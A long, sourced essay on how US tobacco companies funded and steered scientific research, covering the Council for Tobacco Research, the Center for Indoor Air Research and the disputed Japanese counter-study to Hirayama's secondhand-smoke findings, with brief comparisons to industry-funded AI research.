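# What tobacco-funded science teaches about industry-funded AI research

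## How tobacco's sponsored research came to be known

From 1954 until the late 1990s, the large US cigarette companies paid for thousands of scientific studies on smoking, disease and indoor air, many of them by university scientists. These were sponsored studies, meaning research that a company with a stake in the result pays for, wholly or partly. Sponsored studies are ordinary in medicine, nutrition and chemistry, and a reader usually sees only the finished paper and perhaps a line naming the funder. But leaks and lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal papers public, and historians and health researchers have used these "tobacco documents" to compare what a company wanted from a study with what the study reported. Since 2020, a few researchers have applied these findings to technology companies' influence on artificial intelligence (AI) research. How far the comparison holds depends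 partly on how good the tobacco evidence is, and much of it is of a kind that outsiders mostly lack for AI companies.

### The companies turn to science

Evidence against smoking predates the tobacco companies' research programme. In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper connecting smoking with lung cancer (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, 2024). Stronger studies followed in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham described 684 proved cases of lung cancer in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared patients in London hospitals. Both pairs found that heavy smoking was more common among lung cancer patients than among other patients. In 1953 Wynder's group produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their backs.

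Comparisons of patients had shown an association between smoking and lung cancer, but a few eminent statisticians, including R. A. Fisher, doubted that it proved a cause. The companies therefore had real sceptics to support. John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm, persuaded their chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Braun and colleagues describe the plan as amplifying the doubters, partly by funding research. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to give grants to scientists. According to Braun and colleagues, the companies still maintained as late as 1999 that the hazards were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately thought otherwise.

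### From a leak to an archive

For forty years outsiders could only guess at the private side of the tobacco industry's sponsored research. In 1994 an anonymous sender posted several thousand pages from the files of Brown and Williamson, a large cigarette company, to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and a veteran campaigner for smoking restrictions. Glantz and four colleagues, among them the health researcher Lisa Bero, published their analysis in 1995 and a book, *The Cigarette Papers*, the next year. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) dates a change in the whole field of tobacco control to the 1995 analysis. Researchers learned from the documents that the industry had known for decades that its products were addictive and caused cancer. They also learned that lawyers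 controlled some company research so that the findings could stay hidden, while the companies widely publicised other projects because these drew attention to other causes of cancer and heart disease.

Most of the record came from lawsuits that states brought against the companies in the 1990s to recover what the states had spent on treating smokers. The states' lawyers demanded internal files. Forty-six states settled together in November 1998. Their Master Settlement Agreement (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) required the companies to close the Council for Tobacco Research; the Center for Indoor Air Research, which paid for studies of secondhand smoke; and the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying arm. The companies also had to post the documents they had produced in the lawsuits on public websites and keep them there until June 2010.

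The agreement has two important limits as a model. It forbids manufacturers to agree with one another to suppress research into smoking and health, but that clause does not stop a company acting alone from shelving its own results. It also requires companies to publish documents, but they may withhold any that they claim are trade secrets or privileged communications with their lawyers.

The federal government brought its own case on 22 September 1999, under a racketeering law written for organised crime. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years. "They suppressed research, they destroyed documents," she wrote, in a passage that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She did not accept everything: she found no proof that the companies had deliberately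 held back less hazardous cigarettes, and she cleared the smallest defendant, Liggett. An appeal court upheld her findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Her order also barred the companies from re-creating the closed research bodies in form or function, as Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) note in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

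The judgment is useful as evidence of what the companies did, as well as being a legal ruling. Health researchers had by then been reading the documents for a decade, mostly with no one disputing their interpretations. At the trial, the companies' lawyers could dispute what any memo meant and call their own experts, and the judge still found that the companies had suppressed research.

The papers are now in a single searchable archive, which the UCSF Library opened in 2002. The library counts more than 14 million items in it. *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*, a later post on Glantz's blog, gives a total of 17.7 million, including 2.7 million from the e-cigarette company Juul. To end a dispute over access, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds gave $6.25 million to a court fund that supports the collection, according to a Justice Department announcement.

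### How researchers read the documents

Historians have mostly used the archive to write long narratives. Allan Brandt of Harvard, author of *The Cigarette Century* (2007), wrote about the cigarette's history in American medicine, advertising and law. Robert Proctor of Stanford, author of *Golden Holocaust* (2012), studies how companies deliberately produce ignorance. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the tobacco campaign became a model for later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and that a few of the same physicists took part in several of them. The book is the main reason people speak of a tobacco "playbook".

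Health researchers start with a few search terms, then search again using names and project titles from the first documents they find. For *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, Miller and Vijayaraghavan (2022) found 3,000 documents this way. After removing duplicates and irrelevant documents, they examined 300 and based their account on 30.

A reader therefore relies a good deal on the judgement of whoever decided what to discard. Miller and Vijayaraghavan also sorted the company-funded studies they found into "friendly" and "neutral" towards the industry's position, with no label for unfavourable ones. A study that blamed asthma on household allergens more than secondhand smoke counted as friendly. A study can suit a company and still be right, so counting friendly studies cannot show whether the science was bad.

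The archive is incomplete. It holds papers from companies that were sued, and *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* notes that it leaves out Imperial Tobacco, Swedish Match and Japan Tobacco's international arm for the period the paper covers, so a lack of documents need not mean a lack of activity. Companies also destroyed papers, which is why *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* presents its findings as conservative. Other papers are withheld under attorney-client privilege. Miller and Vijayaraghavan could not tell how closely Philip Morris had directed a youth programme that it funded through a basketball team, because the contract was restricted for this reason. If lawyers supervised the most sensitive research, as Gilmore and colleagues describe, privilege is most likely to hide the projects that historians would most want to see. Courts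 have opened some of these files, and the archive keeps papers that lost their protection in separate collections.

Many of the people who study the documents also campaign against the industry. Miller and Vijayaraghavan hope that publicizing its tactics will build support for smoke-free housing, Gilmore and colleagues argue that companies should have no part in making health policies that affect them, and Proctor has testified for smokers who sued. Their campaigning is a reason to be careful about which memos they quote and what labels they use, but a weaker reason to doubt that a memo exists or that a company wrote it, since anyone can look it up.

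### Historians for hire

The companies also hired historians as expert witnesses, and this episode is unusually easy to follow because the historians had to explain their methods under oath. Proctor's *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006) examines medical historians' testimony in US courts from 1990 to 2002. Proctor also listed 36 historians of every kind who had served as expert witnesses for the industry between 1986 and 2005; History News Network's *Testifying for Tobacco* (2010) reproduces the list. The historian Jon Wiener, in The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, put the total at 40 by 2010, compared with three who had testified for the other side.

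They argued from "common knowledge" that Americans had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also argued that there was an "open controversy": doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies acted responsibly when they denied that anyone had proof. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, as Proctor's title suggests, although a defender can reply that folk wisdom and scientific proof are different things.

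The first argument often rested on true facts. In a 1954 Gallup poll, some 90 per cent of respondents had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. But many smokers were unconvinced. In a 1966 survey, 45 per cent of smokers said that cigarettes definitely or probably did not cause lung cancer, or that they did not know. In a 2004 commentary that History News Network reprinted as *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, Proctor says the historians selected facts carefully and made some plain errors, but he does not accuse them of lying. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medical education, wrote in an expert report that no credible evidence linked smoking to lung cancer before 1950, which leaves out several earlier German studies and Ochsner and DeBakey's paper.

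The two sides differed more in the sources they used than in the fees they earned. Ludmerer earned over half a million dollars across at least thirteen cases, and Proctor told The Nation that he had averaged about $40,000 a year over twelve years as a witness, which is nearly as much. Ludmerer said he had thought it honourable to stand up for doing history properly, and Michael Parrish, another defence witness, said smokers bore some responsibility themselves. The historian Louis Kyriakoudes, a witness for smokers, examined the testimony of eighteen industry experts in 27 trials and found that they had left the companies' own archives out of their research. Richard Abrams of Berkeley told The Nation that he had turned the work down because the lawyers would not let him into those archives. However, Proctor lists him among the scholars who consulted for the industry without testifying. Perhaps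 Abrams gave some advice before he refused, but the critics' lists need checking too.

### Where a sponsor can act

Whoever pays for research can affect it at three points, and the work of the hired historians includes an example of each. The first is design, when researchers choose the question, subjects, measures and duration before anyone collects data. Birte Pfleger, a graduate student who searched old newspapers for one defence expert at $25 an hour, recalled that he wanted articles about the dangers of smoking but not the advertisements that made it look glamorous. Counting honestly afterwards could not have corrected a sample that left out the advertisements.

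Framing is how a study describes its results, including the comparisons it stresses and the conclusion it draws. Ludmerer testified that someone else had drafted his original 2002 report to save him time, and that it reflected his views.

The last point is the choice of which results to publish. In 1985 the industry's lawyers considered Robert Sobel, who had written a history of the cigarette, their best-prepared witness, but they dropped him because some of his findings conflicted with the defence. Bero, writing for the European Environment Agency, divides the process similarly, describing the industry's influence on the "collection, interpretation and dissemination" of data about secondhand smoke.

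Other scientists can check a published result by reanalysis or replication. A reanalysis analyses the earlier study's data afresh. A replication collects new data, or reruns the method, to see whether the result comes out again. The 16 Cities Study was an industry-funded survey of how much tobacco smoke nonsmokers breathed. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reanalyses the survey's published tables, separating people by the smoking policy they lived or worked under, and reaches different conclusions. A replication would have required measuring the air around a new set of people.

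Reanalysis and replication catch different faults. A reanalysis can expose slanted framing, but it is limited to the original choice of subjects and measures. A replication can avoid a bad design if the new team changes it. Researchers have needed companies' internal documents to find studies that were never released, because neither check can reveal them.

### Machine learning's different arrangements

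In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, there are fewer steps between sponsor and paper. Companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI run laboratories whose employees write many of the field's best-known papers. Researchers usually post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and then submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, where referees from universities and companies decide within a few months whether to accept it. Conferences have most of the prestige that journals have in medicine. University researchers publish there too, but few universities can afford the computing power that a leading model needs. These researchers often depend on a company for processors, access to a model, or user data that nobody else has, and some also take its grants or work for it part-time.

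A chemist could buy a packet of cigarettes and test the smoke, but someone who wants to test a claim about a private AI model or a social network may need the owner's permission. The UCSF Library lists collections of documents from the tobacco, chemical, drug, food, fossil-fuel and opioid industries, but there is not yet a similar archive for technology companies. People who study these companies work mainly from published papers and declared affiliations, along with some internal Meta documents that courts have unsealed.

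## The Council for Tobacco Research: choosing which questions to fund

The Council for Tobacco Research paid for university science for 45 years, and its grant-holders seem to have been free to publish what they found. The dispute about the Council is mainly over which questions the cigarette companies paid these scientists to study. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) and Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), filed by opposing sides in the federal racketeering case, describe in detail how the Council worked. Advocates wrote both documents, so the internal letters and memos in them are better evidence than the advocates' descriptions.

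### A committee and an advertisement

In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, telegraphed the heads of the other large companies to propose a joint answer to the cancer studies. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December, with advisers from Hill and Knowlton, John Hill's public relations firm. Liggett stayed away, preferring "to ignore the whole controversy". Ten days later Hill and Knowlton proposed that the companies sponsor independent research through a joint committee and announce it nationwide. The executives accepted on 28 December.

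An early Hill and Knowlton planning memo described the client's difficulty as "only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it". Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown and Williamson, thought cancer research could be only half the answer and public relations was the other half. He also expected trouble handling "significantly negative research results".

On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. They granted that doctors of professional standing had done the recent experiments on mice, but denied there was any proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to support research into all phases of tobacco use and health, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity"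 and advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the cigarette industry. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who argues that offering to pay for more research implied that the existing studies were inadequate.

The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee had no staff or offices, so Hill and Knowlton lent it both. Wilson Hoyt, an executive at the firm, became the Committee's executive secretary, and in 1955 he described its major purposes as research and public relations. In an information sheet from the 1960s, Brown and Williamson called a proper separation between the firm and the Committee "virtually impossible" (quoted by the historian Karen Miller, and from her in the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo). In January 1964, the month of the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health, the Committee renamed itself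 the Council for Tobacco Research. It kept its stated purposes and took seven Hill and Knowlton employees onto its own staff.

### Grants through the scientific board

The companies first tried to hire a scientific director, who would recommend members for the advisory board. Scientists were reluctant, so the companies recruited the board first, hoping people would feel more comfortable joining a group. Hill interviewed candidates himself, the companies' research directors screened them, and a committee of lawyers cleared them. The companies invited nine scientists, and seven accepted. The two who refused both had ties to the National Cancer Institute. The board met in April 1954 and chose the geneticist Clarence Cook Little as its chairman. He soon became part-time scientific director as well.

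From then on, a university scientist could apply for a grant, the board would rate the application, and the Committee would pay. The companies controlled the total budget. In 1986 Sheldon Sommers, then the scientific director, testified that relevance to smoking and health was not the main factor in rating an application, and that scientific merit counted for as much or more. A board that rates applications this way can prefer a strong study of cell biology to a weak study of smokers without anyone acting in bad faith.

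The U.S. Department of Justice calculates that the companies paid $473 million into the Council's general fund between 1954 and October 1999. According to Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants, the Council spent more than $300 million on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. In 1986 the Council had put its totals at over $130 million and nearly 2,600 papers. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the research came after 1986, when few scientists outside the industry still doubted that smoking caused lung cancer.

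It is harder to say how much of the Council's research concerned smoking and health. The government argued that most of the money went to other theories of cancer, especially genetic factors and environmental risks, and that hardly any went to the immediate questions about cigarette smoke. Its evidence came largely from people inside the industry. Two British scientists who visited in 1964 reported that the Council supported "only fundamental research of little relevance to present day problems". In 1973 Geoffrey Todd, who ran the British companies' equivalent body, called the Council a backwater. The companies replied that the government had called no scientist who had assessed the funded research. Brandt, testifying for the government, agreed under cross-examination that the Council's grants and contracts, together with the companies' own laboratories, had come to cover every area of research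 on smoking and disease, with "different emphases". The dispute is about those emphases, and a count of the grants by topic would do more to settle it than any of these remarks.

The Council sometimes paid for direct tests. It hired the laboratory Microbiological Associates to expose mice to cigarette smoke. In the first long study, no animal developed lung cancer. In the second, none developed the type of lung cancer that doctors then associated with smoking, and the rise in another type was not statistically significant. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, complained that the programme's main mission "seems to be to prove that smoking causes cancer". The advisory board turned down a third long study in 1980.

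The government accused the companies of cutting off promising work. The companies answered that there was no evidence the board had received Osdene's memo, and that Carol Henry, the project's director, had agreed that the board could reasonably expect another negative result. When the Council published the laboratory's report in 1984, Sommers added a short foreword. Richard Kouri, one of the laboratory's scientists, later called it technically true but "seriously misleading". In 1986 the scientists published their own view that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs, and the Council paid for the time they spent writing the article. The scientists had used a looser test of significance than they had planned. A third study might have shown whether the weak effect was real.

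### Projects that the lawyers chose

In 1965 the companies' lawyers created another way to obtain Council funding for research. Frederick Haas, Liggett's chief lawyer, recorded in November that the lawyers wanted to suggest projects themselves because of the industry's position with Congress and the Federal Trade Commission. Council staff would judge whether the scientific board was likely to approve a project. If approval was unlikely, time was short, or the board had already declined, the project "would be handled independently".

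These became the Council's "special projects". The law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon built databases of the literature on smoking and health to find scientists friendly to the companies' position in lawsuits. A lawyer, or sometimes a member of the Council's staff, proposed a scientist. Either Shook, Hardy and Bacon or another firm, Jacob, Medinger and Finnegan, then sent a recommendation to the companies' chief lawyers, each of whom decided whether his company would pay a share. The Council administered the project, but its scientific board had no vote.

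Richard Hickey's case involved both routes. The Council turned down his ordinary application. In October 1968 a Philip Morris lawyer suggested him for a special project, and by April 1970 the Council's associate scientific director was recommending a second year of funding. In 1974 the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon strongly recommended $50,000 for Carl Seltzer at Harvard, whose published work on smoking the firm considered valuable.

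William Shinn, a partner in the firm, told a 1978 meeting that special projects were the best use of the money and that the Council had acted as a "front" for them, according to a memo by a Philip Morris executive. According to notes from a 1981 lawyers' meeting, projects that the Council's scientific director liked ran under the Council's name, and the lawyers ran the others themselves. The lawyers also kept some projects away from the Council because opponents in a lawsuit might demand the papers. "We did not want it out in the open," said Edwin Jacob, one of the Council's lawyers.

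Special projects cost the companies about $18 million between 1966 and 1990, less than 4 per cent of what they paid into the general fund. In their brief, the companies called the projects legitimate research by independent scientists, funded "for litigation and regulatory purposes" and kept separate from the board's grants. They had even asked recipients to write "special project" in their acknowledgements. But a journal reader would probably not have guessed from those words that lawyers had picked the study. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, discusses special projects under the heading "Joint Research Activity Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers".

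The separation also benefited the companies. In 1967 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown and Williamson, wrote to his counterparts that they had "deliberately isolated" the scientific board from research it might consider controversial or adversarial. He wanted to keep the board isolated to protect its integrity, and to free up money from its share of the budget for special projects and research directly on tobacco.

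### Research as a distraction

Sound research can help a company if it directs attention to causes of harm other than the company's product. This can be called distraction research. One such special project supported work on Swedish twins at the Karolinska Institute. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that people might inherit a tendency both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Identical twins allow a good test of this idea because they have the same genes. If only one twin in each pair smokes and the smokers develop lung cancer more often, heredity cannot explain the difference.

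The question was therefore fair, the method was sound, and the answer could have gone against the companies. But while the work continued, the companies could cite it as a sign that the cause of lung cancer was still unsettled. Their lawyers followed it closely. In March 1977, Shook, Hardy and Bacon sent the companies' chief lawyers its comments on a report the researchers planned to publish.

Other searches for alternative causes produced worse science. In 1969 a Council consultant recommended a special project for the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who wanted to test whether emotional make-up affected cancer, starting with rats bred to differ in neurotic traits. Philip Morris supported giving him more money in 1979. In 2019 King's College London, where Eysenck had worked, found about two dozen of his later papers on personality and fatal disease unsafe. Those papers studied people, so they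 don't discredit the rat work, but they are a reason not to assume that all the research the companies funded into causes other than smoking was sound.

Few smokers or family doctors would have come across a specialist paper on heredity, so the industry used publicity to reach them. By 1962 its newsletter, *Tobacco and Health*, had a circulation of 520,000, including about 315,000 copies for doctors, dentists and medical schools. Hill and Knowlton said the newsletter's main purpose was to present research, often not about tobacco, that suggested other causes of cancer, such as viruses, air pollution and earlier chest illnesses.

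Sugar producers had started doing something similar before the tobacco companies did. Robert Hockett, who became the Committee's associate scientific director in 1954, came from the Sugar Research Foundation. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) report in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* that in 1950 the foundation described the aim of its dental research as controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It later helped fund work on a vaccine against tooth decay, although a vaccine that the US National Institute of Dental Research had investigated failed in hamsters.

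In 1969 the sugar industry sent the same institute a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research applications, and found that the institute had incorporated 78 per cent of the report. The institute's priorities omitted research that could have harmed the industry's interests. The overlap does not prove that the industry changed anyone's mind, since the two bodies may have agreed already. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that many of the tobacco companies' methods came directly from the sugar industry. Hockett's move makes this plausible, but we cannot tell from one appointment which ideas he brought with him.

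### Good science, chosen questions

The companies' main defence was that the Council's science was good. They pointed out that scientists at 300 universities, medical centres and other research organisations had taken its grants, and cited testimony that no grantee had ever complained of interference. Some grantees reported links between smoking and disease, and the Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 Food and Drug Administration document cited Council-funded research hundreds of times. Brandt himself agreed in court that the scientific board "always made the judgment about what to fund".

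A letter from Sommers partly supports the defence. In 1978 the Council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the central nervous system. Sommers protested that the Council should rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research", and two months later it funded the study. The companies took this as proof of the board's independence. But it also shows that lawyers advised on ordinary grants, and that a board member had to threaten to leave before the Council overruled them.

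Historians can accept nearly all of this and still argue that choosing the questions was enough to keep the public in doubt. A company doesn't need false results for that if it can pay honest scientists to study other questions. Philosophers of science have since built formal models of this process, which they call industrial selection, and critics of technology companies' grants for AI ethics have made a similar argument. Yeaman had reached much the same view in 1963, when he wrote that the Committee "has functioned as a public relations operation", however "undefiled" the scientific board and its grants might be.

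The historians' answer is incomplete, because public bodies and universities were studying smoking all along, so the Council's grants alone could not have kept the question open. The companies also had to persuade people that these grants for basic biology were the inquiry into smoking that the Frank Statement had promised.

### The grants as evidence

From 1956 to 1997, the Council published annual reports that listed its grantees and scientific board members and included commentary disputing the case against smoking. It sent the reports to medical editors, college deans and university libraries. In the 1964–65 report, after the Surgeon General had found that cigarettes cause lung cancer, the scientific director wrote that evidence for a direct effect "has not been forthcoming". The grantees' names appeared in the same report, although much of their research had not tested this claim.

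Alexander Spears, Lorillard's research director, wrote in 1974 that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation". He thought the programmes had given the companies some buffer against public and political attack, and background for their strategy in lawsuits. The companies replied that Spears had also listed, among the Council's purposes, learning how smoke affects the human body.

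The companies had taken their case to legislators from the beginning. In April 1954 the Committee sent a booklet of scientists' doubts about the cancer studies to 176,800 doctors and, with a press release, to members of Congress. By 1980 the companies' chief lawyers were discussing how to use medical and scientific witnesses in legislative hearings.

In the racketeering trial, the government accused the companies of promoting a "myth of independent research". The companies offered the grants as evidence against this, citing the totals of money, scientists and publications in their brief. Those totals are good evidence that the companies paid for a great deal of independent science, but do not show how much of it was about smoking.

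## The Center for Indoor Air Research: two studies of secondhand smoke

The Council for Tobacco Research mostly left its grant-holders alone once it had chosen them. When the dispute moved to secondhand smoke, company staff and lawyers also helped to design studies and decide how to present the results. The companies could argue that smokers had accepted a risk, but not that a smoker's wife or colleague had. Indoor smoking restrictions also threatened cigarette sales. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute in 1978 that the long-run answer was to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless.

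### Two routes to the Center's money

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and a Swedish tobacco company joined them in 1994. At first the Center's stated mission was to sponsor objective research on indoor air, including tobacco smoke. In 1992 it removed the reference to tobacco smoke.

Like the Council, the Center had two ways of choosing projects. A board of scientific advisers reviewed applications for "peer-reviewed" projects, and the Center's directors, who were tobacco company executives, reviewed those for "special-reviewed" projects. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the two groups in 1996. From 1989 to 1993 the Center awarded $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to special-reviewed ones. Seventy per cent of the peer-reviewed projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds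 of the special-reviewed projects concerned secondhand smoke. Most of these measured how much smoke people breathed, not whether it made them ill.

So the outside scientists mainly reviewed research on other pollutants, and the executives chose most of the research that bore directly on their product. Bero suggests that the studies the scientists reviewed gave the Center credibility, while those the executives chose gave the companies evidence for hearings and lawsuits. Six scientists with Center funding testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's position. One study that witnesses cited had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

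Fabrication is an extreme case and tells us little about the Center's other projects. Miller and Vijayaraghavan count 142 of these, which cost more than $60 million in total. The companies' influence is easier to judge in two studies from the early 1990s, because researchers can trace them from the first memos to the published papers. The companies considered using the Center as cover for one study, and the Center paid for the other.

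### Hirayama's study and its critics

Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist, began his study in late 1965. Interviewers took a one-page questionnaire about smoking, drinking, diet and work to residents aged 40 and over in 29 health districts and reached about 95 per cent of them, according to Akiba and Kinjo's *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (2020). Hirayama's team then checked death records every year.

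In his 1981 paper, *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, Hirayama compared the lung cancer death rates of 91,540 non-smoking wives over 14 years according to their husbands' smoking habits. Wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the risk of wives of non-smokers, and the risk rose with the amount the husband smoked. The pattern was similar when Hirayama separated the couples by the husband's age and occupation. He had asked about smoking before anyone fell ill, so a diagnosis could not have changed the answers. But he relied on the wives themselves to report whether they smoked.

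The Tobacco Institute announced that three statisticians had found an error in Hirayama's analysis and judged the conclusions "invalid". Time's *Is passive smoking harmful?* reported that one of the three, Nathan Mantel, was more cautious and said his review had raised questions about the study. Mantel objected to how Hirayama had combined his statistics. Other researchers redid the calculation with fuller figures that Hirayama had published in Japanese and confirmed his result.

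Two other objections were harder to dismiss. An American Cancer Society study had followed a large group of Americans and found little or no link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. Its author suggested that Japanese women might be more likely than American women to conceal their smoking. Critics also suggested that families with a smoking husband might eat less healthily or have other bad habits, and that these habits, rather than the smoke, might explain the extra cancers. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding.

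### The plan for a Japanese counter-study

The companies decided to test these objections with a study of their own. Hong and Bero traced the study's history through 48 internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (2002). Executives thought a reply to Hirayama would be credible only if Japanese investigators did the work in Japan. In April 1991 Robert Pages of Philip Morris described a plan with two Japanese scientists as principal investigators and Chris Proctor as a "behind-the-scenes" study director. Proctor, a British scientist, worked for Covington and Burling, a law firm that represented the industry, and later became head of science at British American Tobacco. Pages thought there was a very good chance the data would show that non-smoking Japanese women breathed about as much smoke as Western women, "contrary to what the apologists for Hirayama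 have been saying".

Pages did not think the Center should fund the study, but he thought there might be a reason to say it had, to "hide" the industry's involvement. His colleague Thomas Osdene suggested "a CIAR cover", using the Center's initials. In the end Philip Morris paid for the study, with help from R.J. Reynolds, British American Tobacco and three other companies.

The company side had a larger part in starting the study than Hong and Bero inferred from the files. They thought the project had begun as a grant application to the Center from the two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa. Yano says in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* (2005) that this is wrong and that Proctor approached him in 1991. Peter Lee, a British statistician and long-term consultant to the industry, also says that Proctor drafted the protocol.

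Industry officials edited the proposal and changed some of its objectives. The August 1991 version was labelled "privileged and confidential attorney work product", which protected it from disclosure in lawsuits. Under this version, Covington and Burling would manage the project for $30,000 while staying "remote from any scientific publications". Kagawa would manage the sample analysis and be the principal author. Yano would organise the fieldwork and analyse the data. Lee would advise on the design and interpretation for $5,000, and the planners did not expect him to be a co-author.

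In autumn 1991, interviewers from a market research company went door to door in Osaka and Shizuoka and recruited 200 married women in each city. They described the project as a general health survey, asked about smoking, diet and daily life, and collected urine samples. A laboratory at R.J. Reynolds analysed the samples. Its staff did not know which women had said they smoked, so they could not have biased individual results.

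### A change of author

Yano knew from the start that the money came from tobacco companies. He says Proctor assured him that the scientific facts would be respected, and he expected to write the paper with Proctor and Kagawa. He sent Proctor the data in March and August 1992. By April, a draft already had Yano's and Kagawa's names on it, though Yano says neither of them had written it. He first saw a draft in October. He objected to the interpretation, and Proctor sent back a version with the conclusions "somewhat watered down". In July 1993 Yano wrote that "somewhat fundamental issues" remained. Later that month Proctor asked the companies to let Lee submit the paper instead.

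Lee offered the paper to at least two journals that rejected it before *International Archives of Occupational and Environmental Health* published it in 1995, with Lee as the only author. That journal's editor had sent the manuscript for review to Franz Adlkofer, a scientist who worked for the German cigarette manufacturers' association. Adlkofer met Yano in Tokyo in November 1994, and Yano explained the disagreement to him. Yano assumed that the paper would not be published, and learned that it had been only when he saw Hong and Bero's article, seven years after publication.

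Lee acknowledged Yano's help and "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds later told HealthDay that the research had "very clearly" noted the industry's involvement. The paper named the source of the money, but readers could not have known that a law firm had managed the study, that company officials had edited the proposal, or that the principal investigator disagreed with the conclusions. *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors* (Chapman, 2005) called the episode a flagrant example of attempted ghost authorship. Proctor declined to comment. Chapman edited the journal *Tobacco Control*, which now required authors with industry ties to declare how long the ties had lasted, how much money was involved, and whether anyone else could vet or delay publication. He decided against banning industry papers, partly because a ban would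 exclude "the occasional honest paper".

Yano also criticized anti-smoking campaigners in Japan. He says they relied on misleading translations of Hong and Bero's article when they demanded that his medical school censor his research. He writes that they believed nobody should re-examine Hirayama's work at all.

### Smokers who say they do not smoke

Lee's main argument does not depend on who paid him. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so a woman who smokes but denies it is probably married to a smoker. Women who hide their smoking are therefore more common among the "non-smoking" wives of smokers, and some of them develop lung cancer from their own cigarettes.

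The effect can be large, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that secondhand smoke is harmless, and that lung cancer kills 1 in every 1,000 women who do not smoke and 10 in every 1,000 who do. If 5 per cent of the supposedly non-smoking wives of smokers actually smoke, their group will have 1.45 deaths per 1,000. If only 1 per cent of the supposedly non-smoking wives of non-smokers do, that group will have 1.09. The wives of smokers would appear to have a third more risk from this error alone. For their risk to appear doubled, about 13 per cent of them would have to be hiding their own smoking.

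Independent scientists took the problem seriously. In a 1986 editorial, *Passive smoking*, Peto and Richard Doll (of the 1950 London study) accepted that smokers recorded as nonsmokers could make a risk appear where none existed. They added that studies could also miss a real risk, because reports of smoking contain random mistakes and nearly everyone breathes some smoke, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

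Lee checked the women's answers by measuring their urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. He counted a woman as a smoker if she had more than 100 nanograms of cotinine per milligram of creatinine, a normal waste product. Of the 318 women who said they did not smoke, 28 (8.8 per cent) were above this line, compared with between 1.9 and 3.4 per cent in an earlier study in ten countries. Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis".

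Yano reanalysed the project's full data and disputed the urine test. Of the 78 women who said they smoked, 8 were below the test's cutoff for smokers. Smokers might deny smoking out of embarrassment, but non-smokers were unlikely to claim that they smoked, so Yano suspected that the measurement was wrong. He also had results from a second phase, in June 1992, that Lee's paper did not include. A hundred non-smoking women in Osaka had worn nicotine monitors for a week and kept another in the living room. The nicotine readings agreed with what the women said about their exposure, but the urine measure did not. Yano also found that women who were exposed to smoke and women who were not differed on only 3 of 54 questions about diet and lifestyle, about as many as would be expected by chance. This was evidence against confounding, the other objection to Hirayama's study.

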